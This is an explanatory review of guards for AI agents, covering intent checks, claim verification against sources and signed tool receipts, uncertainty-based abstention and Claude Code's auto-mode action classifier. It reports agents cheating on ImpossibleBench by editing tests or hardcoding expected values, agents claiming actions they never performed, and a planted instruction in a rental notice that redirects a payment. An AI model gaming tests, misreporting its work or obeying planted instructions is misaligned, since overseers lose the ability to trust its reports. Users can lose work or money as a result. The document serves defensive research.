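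These experiments measured resistance to attackers and assumed that the user's own request was sound. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can produce a policy that allows more than the task needs. Progent does let organisations enforce constraints that users never mention, because permanent rules take precedence over the generated policy. More recent work still relies on models to write the policies. *Environment Steering* (2026) gives the model hand-corrected policies as examples, but concedes that the generated policies may be too strict or too permissive.

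### Checking the reason for an action

In *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026), a model manages cloud infrastructure but cannot send commands directly. For each action, it writes a structured intent with four fields: the type of action, the target, any parameters and a justification. In one example, it proposes shutting down a machine called "Node-A7x" because of "Memory exhaustion". The name is a placeholder, since the system hides the machine's real identity from the model.

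An intent has to pass two checks before it takes effect. One compares it with the organisation's rules and the true state of the system, and blocks actions such as deleting an active production database. The other compares the model's justification with live measurements. If the model proposes shutting down a machine because its processor is overloaded, but the load is only 15 per cent, the system blocks the shutdown. He and Yu tested a prototype on 10,000 simulated intents, of which 2,500 were unsafe. The rules blocked 2,325 of these, and the comparison with measurements blocked the other 175. All 7,500 acceptable intents ran.

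The test's design probably explains much of this perfect score. Every unsafe intent either broke a rule or came with a reason that the measurements contradicted. Suppose the intent record names job 812, but the agent on the cluster proposes cancelling job 807 because "the owner asked to cancel her job". She owns job 807, she did ask to cancel a job, and no rule forbids it, so both checks could pass and she would lose nine hours of work. He and Yu's formal guarantee assumes that the system has all the information it needs to judge whether an intent is correct and safe, which here would include the intent record.

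*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that compares a coding agent's stated purpose for a shell command with what the command did. The harness blocks the command unless the model declares it as one of seven types and gives a reason of at least 20 characters. Collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work are read-only types. The other four are setting up, making a lasting change, reverting a change and cleaning up. The harness compares the files before and after the command. If a command declared as a hypothesis test has altered a file, the harness records a contradiction.

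Bobadilla and colleagues tested this on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating, either by editing the tests or by tailoring its code to the faulty ones. Two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. In 44 of those, the model's stated reasons revealed the cheating. One stated reason described replacing a formula with a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values". Comparing the declared types with the effects exposed only 3 runs, all among those 44.

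The comparison found so little mainly because the models made most of their changes with file-editing tools. They edited files with these tools 1,989 times and declared only 137 shell commands as changing anything. The harness assigns the type for file-editing tools, so the model makes no claim to check against the effects.

The system's success therefore depended on the models' candour. Bobadilla and colleagues ran it in a mode that recorded problems without acting on them, so an incriminating reason had no consequences for the model. If training penalised such reasons, models might learn to write blander ones. Two people judged the reasons only in runs that involved cheating, so the experiment did not measure a false positive rate for honest work. The prototype also checks only files in the agent's workspace. Cancelling a job changes a queue on another machine, so a version for the cluster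 would have to compare the queue before and after the command.

### Giving the model one step at a time

For routine work, an organisation can write the steps itself. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) compared two ways of giving an agent such a procedure. In one, the model received the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server released one step, waited for a structured report of what the model had done, and then released the next. They ran 15,475 trials with four open-weight models on 13 kinds of task from SOP-Bench, a benchmark of business procedures with simulated tools.

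The table gives results for 12 of the 13 kinds of task, with the whole procedure first and the step-by-step version second. Adherence is the share of trials in which the model called at least half of the expected tools. Consistency is the share of those trials that followed the most common sequence of calls. Grounded accuracy counts correct answers only from trials that met the adherence standard, while the last column counts all correct answers.

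| Model | Adherence | Consistency | Grounded accuracy | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Ministral, the smallest model, could often carry out individual steps but had trouble working out the procedure from a long document. Short instructions removed that difficulty. But about two thirds of its 6.5-point gain came from correct answers that now included the required work. Its total number of correct answers rose so little that the increase could be due to chance.

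The larger models had less to gain because they already followed the procedure most of the time. The step-by-step version also removed some shortcuts that had led them to correct answers. On a task about checking business customers, between 31 and 49 per cent of each model's correct answers had come from trials in which it skipped more than half of the expected tools. The step-by-step version reduced that share to between 0 and 8 per cent. DeepSeek's correct answers on this task fell from 73 to 35 out of 90, almost entirely because it lost the ones it had reached without most of the expected tools. That loss may be more acceptable to a company that must show it carried out the checks than to one that only needs the right answer.

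Models working one step at a time also can't look ahead. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy fell by 21.6 points on a video-classification procedure with many branches, but rose by 39.8 points on a false-traffic detection task where models had often skipped steps.

The stronger models mainly gained predictability, and even that gain depends on how it is measured. The improvement in consistency was statistically clear only for DeepSeek and GLM. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool instead of half of them, adherence fell from 87 to 84 per cent for GLM and from 89 to 83 per cent for Kimi. They had also corrected the procedures using records from step-by-step runs on the same tasks, which may have favoured that method.

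The step-by-step version cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much. Kimi's average cost per trial, for example, rose from 2.1 to 4.4 cents. At each step, the system sent the model the whole conversation so far. It did not use prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse text it has already processed. Schabert and Peters expect caching to reduce the extra cost substantially.

### When the record gets the user wrong

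Enforcing a record strictly also enforces its mistakes. In Schabert and Peters's pilot runs, one customer-service procedure had the model consider escalating a case before considering whether somebody had already resolved it. On this task, delivering the procedure step by step scored 14 points below giving the model the full prompt. The researchers used the reports for each step to locate the fault, and the gap shrank to 4 points after they had the order changed.

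Mistakes about scope are harder to notice. In *Intent Contracts* (2026), a planner writes a contract listing what the agent will change, and a separate executor carries it out. In a benchmark, the agent changed 56 objects, all of which the contracts had listed in advance. But the agent completed tasks safely only when the request gave exact identifiers, and then in only 12 of 24 cases. If the planner takes "my batch of jobs" to include somebody else's jobs, the contract precisely describes the wrong set, and the executor cannot detect the mistake.

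A model can also lose a condition while translating a clear request into rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes rules that gave every nurse the access intended for "the assigned nurse". Such rules can pass all the technical checks on their form. When a model wrote the rules directly, it left out the ownership condition in 60 per cent of the rules that needed one, and the status condition in 44 per cent of the rules that needed one. The researcher's request needs both conditions, because the job must be hers and must still be waiting. Before it acts, the agent could tell her, "I'll cancel job 812 and leave 807 running," which she can check much more easily than a page of rules.

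### When the record goes out of date

A correct record can become wrong while the agent is working. Job 812 might start running after the agent reads the queue but before it sends the cancel command. One protection is a version number that increases whenever the job's entry changes. If the number has gone up since the agent read it, the layer blocks the command. This protects a job that has started, but it also blocks the cancellation if an administrator has only added a note. The layer can instead check directly whether the job is still waiting.

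*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the version check and the condition check on 16 operations, including cancelling a queued job. In scripted tests on a real database, neither check let through an unsafe change of the kinds their rules covered. But in 1,600 cases where the intervening change was harmless or irrelevant, the version check blocked 80 per cent of the actions and the condition check blocked none.

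The reliability of version checks also depends on whether the model or the control layer supplies the version number. In a test with proposals from three small models, relying on the number the model wrote led to unsafe changes in 4.9 per cent of decisions. Models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had seen, which could match the new version by chance. There were no unsafe changes when the layer used the number it had recorded itself.

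Condition checks miss hazards that nobody thought to include. When Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their rules didn't cover, the condition check let all five through. These included an approval that had expired and a quota that had run out since the agent last looked.

The user's aim can change too. Suppose the researcher writes, "Leave it, I need those results after all." The layer can withdraw the record at once, but the command may already be on its way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that asking a task to stop doesn't prove that it has stopped. Revoking an access token, a digital pass that a program presents to another system, may not cancel other credentials derived from it or work that the other system has already accepted. The layer should therefore confirm with the queue that job 812 is still there before telling her the job is safe.

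The agent may also revise its plan partway through. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking a replacement goal against what is still permitted after the work already done, rather than against the agent's original permissions. The researcher's record allows one cancellation, so once the agent has cancelled job 812, a new plan that also cancels job 807 would fail this check. If she wants both cancelled, she has to make a new request, which the layer can store as a second version beside the first.

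## Checking what the model says

After cancelling job 812, the agent tells the researcher, "I've cancelled job 812. The cluster doesn't charge for jobs that never started. Job 807 should finish by about six." She is reading on her phone and can't see the queue. An epistemic guard can check these sentences before they reach her, but it needs a different source to check each one against.

| Statement | What the guard compares it with | What a match shows |
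|---|---|---|
| "The cluster doesn't charge for jobs that never started." | A source text, here the cluster's manual | The manual supports the sentence |
| "I've cancelled job 812." | A record of what the agent did | A cancel command ran on job 812 and the server reported success |
| "Job 807 should finish by about six." | The model's own uncertainty | The model gives much the same answer when asked again |

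Checking the model's uncertainty gives the weakest assurance because it uses no evidence from outside the model. But it is the only option when the guard has no document or log to check against, as with many questions people ask a chatbot.

### From an answer to a verdict

Most guards first split the answer into claims, short statements that can each be right or wrong, because a check on a long answer as a whole can easily miss one false sentence among many true ones. But splitting can also cause errors by separating a claim from its context. If the answer contains "Job 812 has gone from the queue, and it won't appear on your bill", the second claim is unclear without the first, because "it" refers to Job 812. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) reports that such pronouns are the main bottleneck in its system,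 HallDetect, because they produce false contradictions. HallDetect uses a language model to extract the claims and instructs it to copy each one exactly, however implausible. If the model corrected a false claim while copying it, the next step would miss the error.

The guard then looks for evidence for or against each claim. If the manual supports the sentence about charges, the guard passes it. If the manual doesn't mention charges, the guard can add a hedge, such as "I couldn't confirm this in the manual." If the manual contradicts the sentence, the guard can return it to the model with the conflicting passage and ask for a new version. It can also withhold the sentence or the whole answer.

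Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes withholding as little as possible. The system gives each claim a weight, sends the user the set of acceptable claims with the greatest total weight, and logs the claims it dropped. This is more useful than refusing to answer, but removing a claim can change the meaning of the text around it. If the answer is "Cancelling is free, but it erases your temporary files", and the guard fails to find the passage about temporary files, the user will read only "Cancelling is free." A guard that edits answers therefore needs to keep a warning together with the statement it qualifies.

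### Whether a passage supports a claim

Source checks test whether a passage entails a claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage would also have to accept the claim. "Jobs cost nothing until they start running" entails "The cluster doesn't charge for jobs that never started." It contradicts "Every job costs at least one credit", and it is neutral about "Cancelled jobs stay in the queue for a day", which it neither supports nor rules out. Similar wording isn't enough, since "Jobs cost nothing once they start running" has almost the same words but a very different meaning. Guards often use a small model trained to recognise these relations and estimate the probability of each.

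HallDetect extracts up to ten claims from an answer. It then divides the source at five scales, from the whole document in one piece to 16 short pieces, and compares every claim with every piece. The score for a claim is:

score = highest probability of support in any piece − highest probability of contradiction in any piece

Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with made-up probabilities for a summary of a news report about a transit plan. The summary claims that the council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend a light-rail line, which the article supports, so the claim scores 0.93 − 0.04 = 0.89. The summary also claims that the mayor opposed the plan, but in the article the mayor speaks in its favour, so this claim scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68. A third claim, that the new stations will have underground parking, scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15 because the article never mentions parking. A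 reviewer can see which sentence produced each score without rereading the article.

HallDetect flags the whole answer if any claim scores zero or less. Otherwise, it takes the geometric mean of the scores, an average that low values pull down sharply, and flags the answer if the result is 0.5 or less. This rule is stricter about claims that contradict the source than about claims the source doesn't mention, which should score near zero but may score slightly above it. If nine claims score 0.9 and an invented one scores 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.67 and the answer passes.

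On a benchmark of news summaries, HallDetect flagged 97 per cent of the unfaithful ones when it used Mistral-7B to extract the claims, and 63 per cent of its flags were correct. When Oukelmoun and colleagues instead gave the entailment model the whole article and summary at once, it caught only 52 per cent of the unfaithful summaries, but 83 per cent of its flags were correct. Checking each claim against pieces of the article found many more errors but raised more false alarms. Comparing the summary with five fresh summaries of the same article did nearly as well as HallDetect. It caught 99 per cent of the unfaithful summaries, and 58 per cent of its flags were correct. Summaries of conversations were much harder to check, and only 22 per cent of HallDetect's flags on them were correct. These results come from single runs with models from 2024, and the paper does not compare HallDetect with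 MiniCheck, the specialised fact-checker most like it.

Checking a claim against a long source in a single pass can miss a subtle contradiction in one sentence, while checking it only against short pieces can miss evidence spread over several pages. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a system that checks each claim against overlapping pieces of the source, then uses the result to guide a second check against the whole text.

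A guard also needs to measure support and contradiction separately. In Koomullil's example, a clinical tool reports 95 per cent support for a recommendation, even though the drug label it retrieved contradicts one of the claims, that the patient's kidney function is within the drug's range. An average level of support hides this contradiction. His system sorts claims by whether the sources support them, contradict them, do both or do neither, and it blocks an answer when the contradicted and disputed claims carry too much weight.

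In a pilot on HotpotQA, a public question-answering benchmark, this check caught every contradiction that Koomullil had planted, with a false positive rate of 6.4 per cent. A simpler check based on text similarity could catch them all only with a false positive rate of 26.6 per cent. Koomullil had revised the six hypotheses over several versions before the run that confirmed them all. Planted contradictions may also be easier to find than the ones models produce on their own.

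### A correct answer without its warning

Now the researcher asks, "What happens if I cancel job 807?" The cluster's manual has three sentences on the subject: "Cancelling a job frees its machines at once. You pay only for the hours it has used. Cancelling also erases everything the job has written to temporary storage." The model replies, "Cancelling job 807 frees its machines at once, and you pay only for the hours it has used."

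The guard splits the answer into two claims. The manual's first sentence entails one, its second entails the other, and nothing in the manual contradicts either. The answer passes, so the researcher cancels the job and loses nine hours of results.

A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped, because both claims deserve a nearly perfect score. The guard looks for each claim of the answer in the manual, and the missing warning isn't a claim of the answer. To notice it, the guard has to work in the opposite direction and look for each fact of the manual in the answer:

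| Fact in the manual | Is it in the answer? |
|---|---|
| Cancelling frees the machines at once | Yes |
| The user pays only for the hours used | Yes |
| Cancelling erases the job's temporary storage | No |

An ordinary entailment check can catch a lost caveat when the caveat belongs to the same statement. For example, the manual's sentence "You pay only for the hours used if you cancel within a day" does not entail an answer that leaves out the condition. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which examines how well models back up clinical claims with exact quotations, distinguishes several such errors. Scope inflation extends a statement about a particular group to everyone. Strength inflation turns "may consider" into "should". An unsupported addition is a point the quotation doesn't cover. The repair depends on the type of error. The guard can restore a dropped condition from the passage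 it already has, but an unsupported addition needs another source or must be removed.

Omissions seem to mislead in a similar way in journalism. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) finds that misleading news previews usually distort a story's implications, most often by leaving out background, and rarely change its topic.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how often automated checks overlook omissions in medical notes. AI scribes draft these notes from recorded consultations, and a second language model, called a judge, often checks the draft against the transcript. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one. Random guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was between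 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for missing ones. Rewording the instructions, combining several votes and optimising the prompt automatically changed how readily the judges flagged errors, but did not make them useful for finding omissions.

Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note worked better. When a program checked the facts one at a time, it flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 per cent of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure flagged 36.9 and 6.2 per cent. Even the single prompt, which caught more omissions, missed more than 60 per cent of the flawed notes. Both methods had particular trouble when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when a note no longer recorded an examination finding but still cited it in the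 diagnosis. Fox works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems. The team has released the benchmark and its prompts for others to test.

If a guard required answers to include every fact in a source, they would be too long, so it also has to assess which facts matter. Fox and colleagues found this difficult to automate. Two models that graded the importance of the same details without a rubric agreed barely more than chance, with a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another pair of models, using a written rubric on a larger set of details, reached 0.66. In the researcher's case, the record of her intent could help because it lists deleting files among the forbidden effects. A guard with both the record and the manual could require the answer to mention the temporary storage.

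### Matching claims to signed records

Checking a claim such as "I've cancelled job 812" requires a different kind of evidence, because a manual can't show whether the agent cancelled the job. Maxwell's Epistemic Guard (November 2026), a library that makes a detailed attempt at this check, compares such claims with signed receipts for tool calls.

The program that signs the receipts relays every message between the agent and its tools. It distinguishes four outcomes: the tool finishes normally, runs and reports an error, rejects the call before running it, or crashes partway through. Only a normal finish can support a claim of success. The program keeps its signing key away from the agent and the tools, so neither can forge a receipt. Each log entry depends mathematically on the earlier ones, so any later change to the log can be detected.

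The guard checks the draft reply for claims of completed actions. It first sets aside negations, conditional sentences, quotations and code, then uses a small language model to score the remaining clauses. "Job 812 is now off the queue" claims a completed action even though it doesn't contain the word "cancel", while "I can cancel job 812" does not. Simple word patterns miss many such indirect claims. A version of the guard that relied on them caught only 30 per cent of the unsupported claims in Maxwell's main test.

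The guard then compares each claim with the successful receipts from the same turn. The type of action, the number of actions and any named target must match. A receipt for cancelling job 807 doesn't support a claim about job 812, or a claim to have cancelled two jobs. If the guard finds no match, it marks the unsupported words and prompts the model to rewrite the reply.

Maxwell tested the guard on a fixed benchmark of 250 cases and on 60 live cases, in which agents called tools through the relay program and some calls failed.

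| | 250 fixed cases | 60 live cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.2% | 76.67% |
| False positive rate | 10.16% (13 of 128) | 38.24% (13 of 34) |
| Miss rate | 3.28% (4 of 122) | 3.85% (1 of 26) |

The guard missed few false claims in either test, but in the live cases it also flagged more than a third of the acceptable replies. Six of these 13 false positives involved tools it didn't recognise, such as one for running database commands. The other seven were honest reports of failure in the form "attempted X, but failed". The guard split these at the comma and treated the first half as a claim of success.

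Maxwell accepts many false alarms because each leads to one rewrite, while a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. This makes sense if the rewrite only makes the sentence clearer. But the model might respond to the prompt by dropping a true report of failure, and the tests did not measure how the rewrites turned out. In ordinary use, where false claims are probably rarer than in these tests, a larger share of the flags would be mistaken.

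The higher score on the fixed cases is also weak evidence about the matching step. In 100 of them, the models had no tools, so there were no receipts to match and any claim to have acted was false. On these cases, the guard scored 91.0 per cent both with and without its matching step. The live cases give clearer evidence that the receipts help, because the false positive rate rose from 38 to 71 per cent without them. But there were only 60 live cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the guard's accuracy runs from about 65 to 86 per cent. A general-purpose model with 12 billion parameters, given the list of executed tools and told to allow or block each reply, scored 80.0 per cent on the same cases. The difference between it and the guard could easily be due to chance, although the guard has the advantage of running on an ordinary processor.

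Maxwell wrote the paper alone and founded a company called Roll Solo. He built the guard and assembled the tests. The labels for the fixed cases came partly from him and partly from language models whose work he audited, and nobody studied whether several people would agree on them. The labels for the live cases came from applying rules, fixed in advance, to what had happened to each tool call. After fixing the benchmark, he changed some of the matching rules to make the guard more secure, which lowered its accuracy on the fixed cases from 94.4 to 93.2 per cent. An independent test on other people's tools would be much more informative than either of his figures.

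The library also controls what the agent can store for later sessions. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had cancelled job 812, it might rely on that record the following week. The database accepts an entry only if it has a valid signature from a permitted kind of source, and the model's own narration can't be given one. In a test, the database blocked all 100 unauthorised entries and accepted all 200 authorised ones. Perfect results are less surprising here because checking a signature doesn't require interpreting language.

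### Asking the same question again

The agent's estimate that job 807 will finish by about six has no receipt, and the manual can't confirm it. A guard can still ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. The best-known version of this check is semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it in *Nature* in 2024, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026). Semantic entropy uses the same measure of uncertainty as the threshold rule for clarifying questions, but applies it to possible answers instead of possible readings of a request.

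The guard first collects a number of answers, for example ten. It then groups the ones that mean the same thing, using entailment in both directions. "Around six" and "about 18:00" entail each other and go into one group, while "by ten tonight" goes into another. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the answers in each group, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

If all ten answers fall into one group, H is 0. If they split into groups of seven, two and one, H is about 1.16 bits. The original method weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a guard can count the answers instead when a commercial model doesn't provide those probabilities. Grouping by meaning is essential because a model that phrases one answer in ten ways would otherwise appear very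 uncertain.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), a newer variant, represents each answer as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and groups answers whose numbers are close together, so it needs no entailment model. Other researchers try to estimate the entropy from the model's internal state after one pass, because sampling several answers multiplies the computation by five to ten.

### Answering less to be wrong less often

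A guard with an uncertainty score can abstain, which means withholding an answer that is too likely to be wrong. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) places abstention within selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer. These invented figures for 100 questions show the trade-off.

| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers | Correct answers withheld |
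|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0 |
| Answer unless the samples disagree strongly | 70 | 14 | 20% | 14 |
| Answer only if all samples agree | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 35 |

The strictest rule prevents 25 wrong answers, but it withholds half of the 70 correct ones. A person who can easily look things up elsewhere might accept that, while someone with no other source of help might prefer the second rule with a warning.

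*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to choose the threshold. A developer decides on an acceptable error rate and takes a set of questions with known answers. The developer then picks the most permissive threshold that keeps the error rate among the answered questions at or below the target. The method assumes that later questions will resemble the ones in the set.

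In the invented example, no threshold can bring the error rate down to 5 per cent. Five of the 40 answers with perfect agreement are wrong, and entropy can't separate them from the other 35 because all 40 score zero. Phillips and colleagues found this problem in real models. On general-knowledge questions, a small Qwen model gave many answers with almost no entropy, some right and some wrong. On biomedical questions, checks based on entropy could bring Ministral 8B's error rate down to 15 per cent only by withholding nearly all the answers.

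To separate these cases, Phillips and colleagues added a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer will be correct. They measured how often each method gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. On the general-knowledge questions, the rate for a Llama model was 88 per cent with semantic entropy and 81 per cent with the probe. For Qwen, the figures were 84 and 89 per cent. Combining the two generally gave better results than entropy alone, although on the hardest medical questions adding the probe didn't reliably help semantic entropy meet its target error rate.

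The experiments covered only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how common confident errors are in the largest current models. The probe also needs labelled examples and access to the model's internal state, and a company renting a model usually doesn't have that access. It could instead compare answers from several different models. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that disagreement between models exposed confident errors in code that comparing one model's answers with each other tended to miss. This method should work less well when the models have learned the same mistake.

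### Guarding the reader's part of the work

*Evaluating Epistemic Guardrails in AI Reading Assistants* (Agustin, 2026) uses a similar term differently, for limits on how much of the interpretation an assistant does for the reader. An assistant can give an accurate summary that the text fully supports and still exceed such a limit, because the student who asked for it no longer has to work out the argument.

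Agustin audited TextWalk, a prototype built on GPT-5.3 Instant with instructions to guide readers through a text without replacing the reading. He gave it the same ten prompts about each of 12 analytical texts, which produced 120 responses. The first prompts were requests for ordinary help, such as identifying the main idea, followed by questions about the author's claims and assumptions, and then requests for shortcuts, including a summary "so I don't have to read it". He scored each response out of five, based on whether it began with the structure of the text, kept to the role of an assistant, tied its explanations to the passage, left room for other interpretations and resisted requests to replace the reading.

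He classed 20 responses as only partly compliant. Most of these answered the questions about claims and assumptions, where the assistant tended to supply the interpretation. It resisted the bluntest requests for shortcuts more consistently, and when the final prompt asked for an answer ready to write down, it followed the rules for all 12 texts. A filter that caught only obvious requests to do the reader's work would therefore have missed most of the lapses.

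The audit did not measure accuracy or whether anyone learned more. Agustin did the main scoring alone, with a rubric based on the prototype's own aims. When he had Claude and Gemini rescore the responses, Claude scored much more strictly than Gemini. Their scores agreed fairly well on whether a response was tied to the text, but much less on whether it left the reader enough to do. An automatic guard of this kind would need a settled standard for how much to leave to the reader before it could enforce anything.

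### What a match cannot establish

The manual may support the sentence about charges and still be wrong, perhaps because the administrators changed the charges last month. Oukelmoun and colleagues warn that their score measures consistency with the supplied source, not whether the source is true. Even documents that people write carefully can contain many errors. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' reference notes with the transcripts of the consultations, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. A guard that used those notes as its source would have approved some false statements and flagged some true ones.

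Consulting more sources helps only if they are independent. Maxwell's library tries to detect web pages that repeat the same report, so that three copies of a rumour count as one source. It recognised every set of copies when about 15 per cent of the wording had changed, 40 per cent of the sets when about 30 per cent had changed, and none when about 45 per cent had changed. It would therefore count three heavily rewritten copies of a rumour as three separate confirmations.

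A signed receipt has a similar limit, since a faulty server can report success while job 812 is still in the queue. The guard can also check the queue, which would catch many of these faults, but then it depends on the queue being correct.

Combining several kinds of guard doesn't help when they share a mistake. Koomullil acknowledges that his system cannot catch an error that the model repeats in every sample and that a corrupted set of documents also contains. If the model has learned that unstarted jobs are free and an outdated manual contains the same error, the sentence will pass both the source check and the agreement check. The layer should show the researcher what it compared the sentence with, for example "matches the cluster manual, last updated in March", so she can decide whether that is good enough.

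## Checking what the model is about to do

An action guard has to answer two questions about a proposed tool call: could it do harm, and did the user authorise it? One answer doesn't settle the other. In response to "clean up old branches", for example, a coding agent might propose any of these calls:

| Proposed call | Could it do lasting harm? | Did the programmer authorise it? |
|---|---|---|
| List the branches on the server | No | Yes, because the clean-up needs the list |
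| Delete local copies of branches that are also on the server | Hardly, because the server still has them | Yes |
| Delete every server branch whose name matches a pattern | Yes | Unclear |
| Delete the server branch "login-fix", after she asked for exactly that | Yes | Yes |

The last two calls do the same kind of damage, so a guard that judged only the harm would have to treat them alike. A guard that reads only the tool's name can also fail to tell calls apart. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The task needs a call that changes standing order 7 to 1,200. An instruction that an attacker planted in the notice directs the agent to use the same tool to redirect standing order 6 to a stranger's account, so only the arguments distinguish the two calls.

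Harm is usually easier to judge because it depends on what the action does, regardless of who asked for it. *Ajar* grades harm by whether anyone can undo the effect and how far it reaches. A read or a draft that affects only the user has a weight of 1, while an irreversible action that affects other people or money has a weight of 27. A developer can write grades like these once and apply them to every user.

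Authorisation depends on what a particular user said and meant. The delete command clearly removes shared branches, but neither the command nor the programmer's four words show whether she wanted that. Anthropic describes a similar incident in which a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. In both cases, the agent guessed what the request left out and acted as if the user had said it.

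### Which actions get a check

Claude Code's auto mode is meant to answer both questions before an action runs. At first, developers had to enable it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for new sessions on three paid plans from 14 August, after tests in which it caught more dangerous commands than human approvers did.

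Most actions never reach the classifier, the model that decides whether to allow or block a proposed action. Ordinary rules apply first, including any the user has written to allow or forbid particular commands. Auto mode suspends the user's broadest permissions, such as one that allows every shell command, because they would let the most damaging commands through unchecked. It then allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading files or searching text, and edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

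Auto mode therefore considers authorisation only where a mistake could be serious. Sharma and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a guard should refuse any call the task doesn't need. In the rent example, checking the account balance would be harmless, but they count it as excess because the task never uses the balance. Their standard limits what a hijacked agent could do later. Auto mode's more lenient standard suits programming, where an agent often has to read files before it knows which ones matter.

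### A quick filter and a slower review

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that decides without reasoning whether to block the action, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter doesn't block the action, it runs. Otherwise, the same model receives the same material again, with a different final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. The second verdict is final, and if it is to block, the agent gets the call back with a reason.

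In both stages, the prompt tells the classifier to judge the real effect of an action, not just the wording of the command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the contents of the script. It treats commands joined together as one action.

The model then compares the action with a list of block rules. In March 2026, the list had more than twenty rules, covering actions that destroy data or send it outside the organisation, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass review and affect other people's work. Next, the model checks a few exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. Finally, it considers the user's intent.

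Anthropic has since changed some of these rules. In March, they blocked pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. Anthropic's documentation from November allows this by default, subject to a check of what the changes contain. The rules on deletion are now more detailed. An agent may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, but it may not use a command on a shared cluster that affects more than the job the user named.

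Auto mode also handles one kind of failure more strictly than Claude Code's hooks, which usually let an action proceed if they crash. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions, and Claude Code denies any action for which they return no verdict.

### What the reviewer reads

In the March design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed everything the agent wrote about its actions, so that an argument such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" couldn't influence the classifier's decision. It also removed tool results, where an attacker's instructions would appear.

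For the branch deletion, the classifier would receive the request to clean up old branches and the delete command, but not the server's list of branches, so it couldn't determine who had created them. It should still block the call, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the programmer might have meant only her local branches.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with two other sets of evidence. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overreach, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read and includes more of the agent's own account. The classifier missed the least overreach when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A guard can judge much of the harm without reading the conversation, but it needs the user's words to tell whether an action was authorised.

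Removing tool results means the classifier can't always tell where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in the queue or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in return for better protection against planted instructions.

Later versions give the classifier some of the facts it was missing. Before running a command that could discard unsaved code changes, the Claude Code program checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives the project's standing instructions to the agent and can consider whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination. Much of this evidence comes from the surrounding program, so the agent has less opportunity to slant it.

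More context appears to have helped. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, mainly by adding context of this kind. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent across two sets of attacks, one that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and one that it had not. On the unshared set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. The attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would attempt unprompted, so these miss rates are not estimates for ordinary use.

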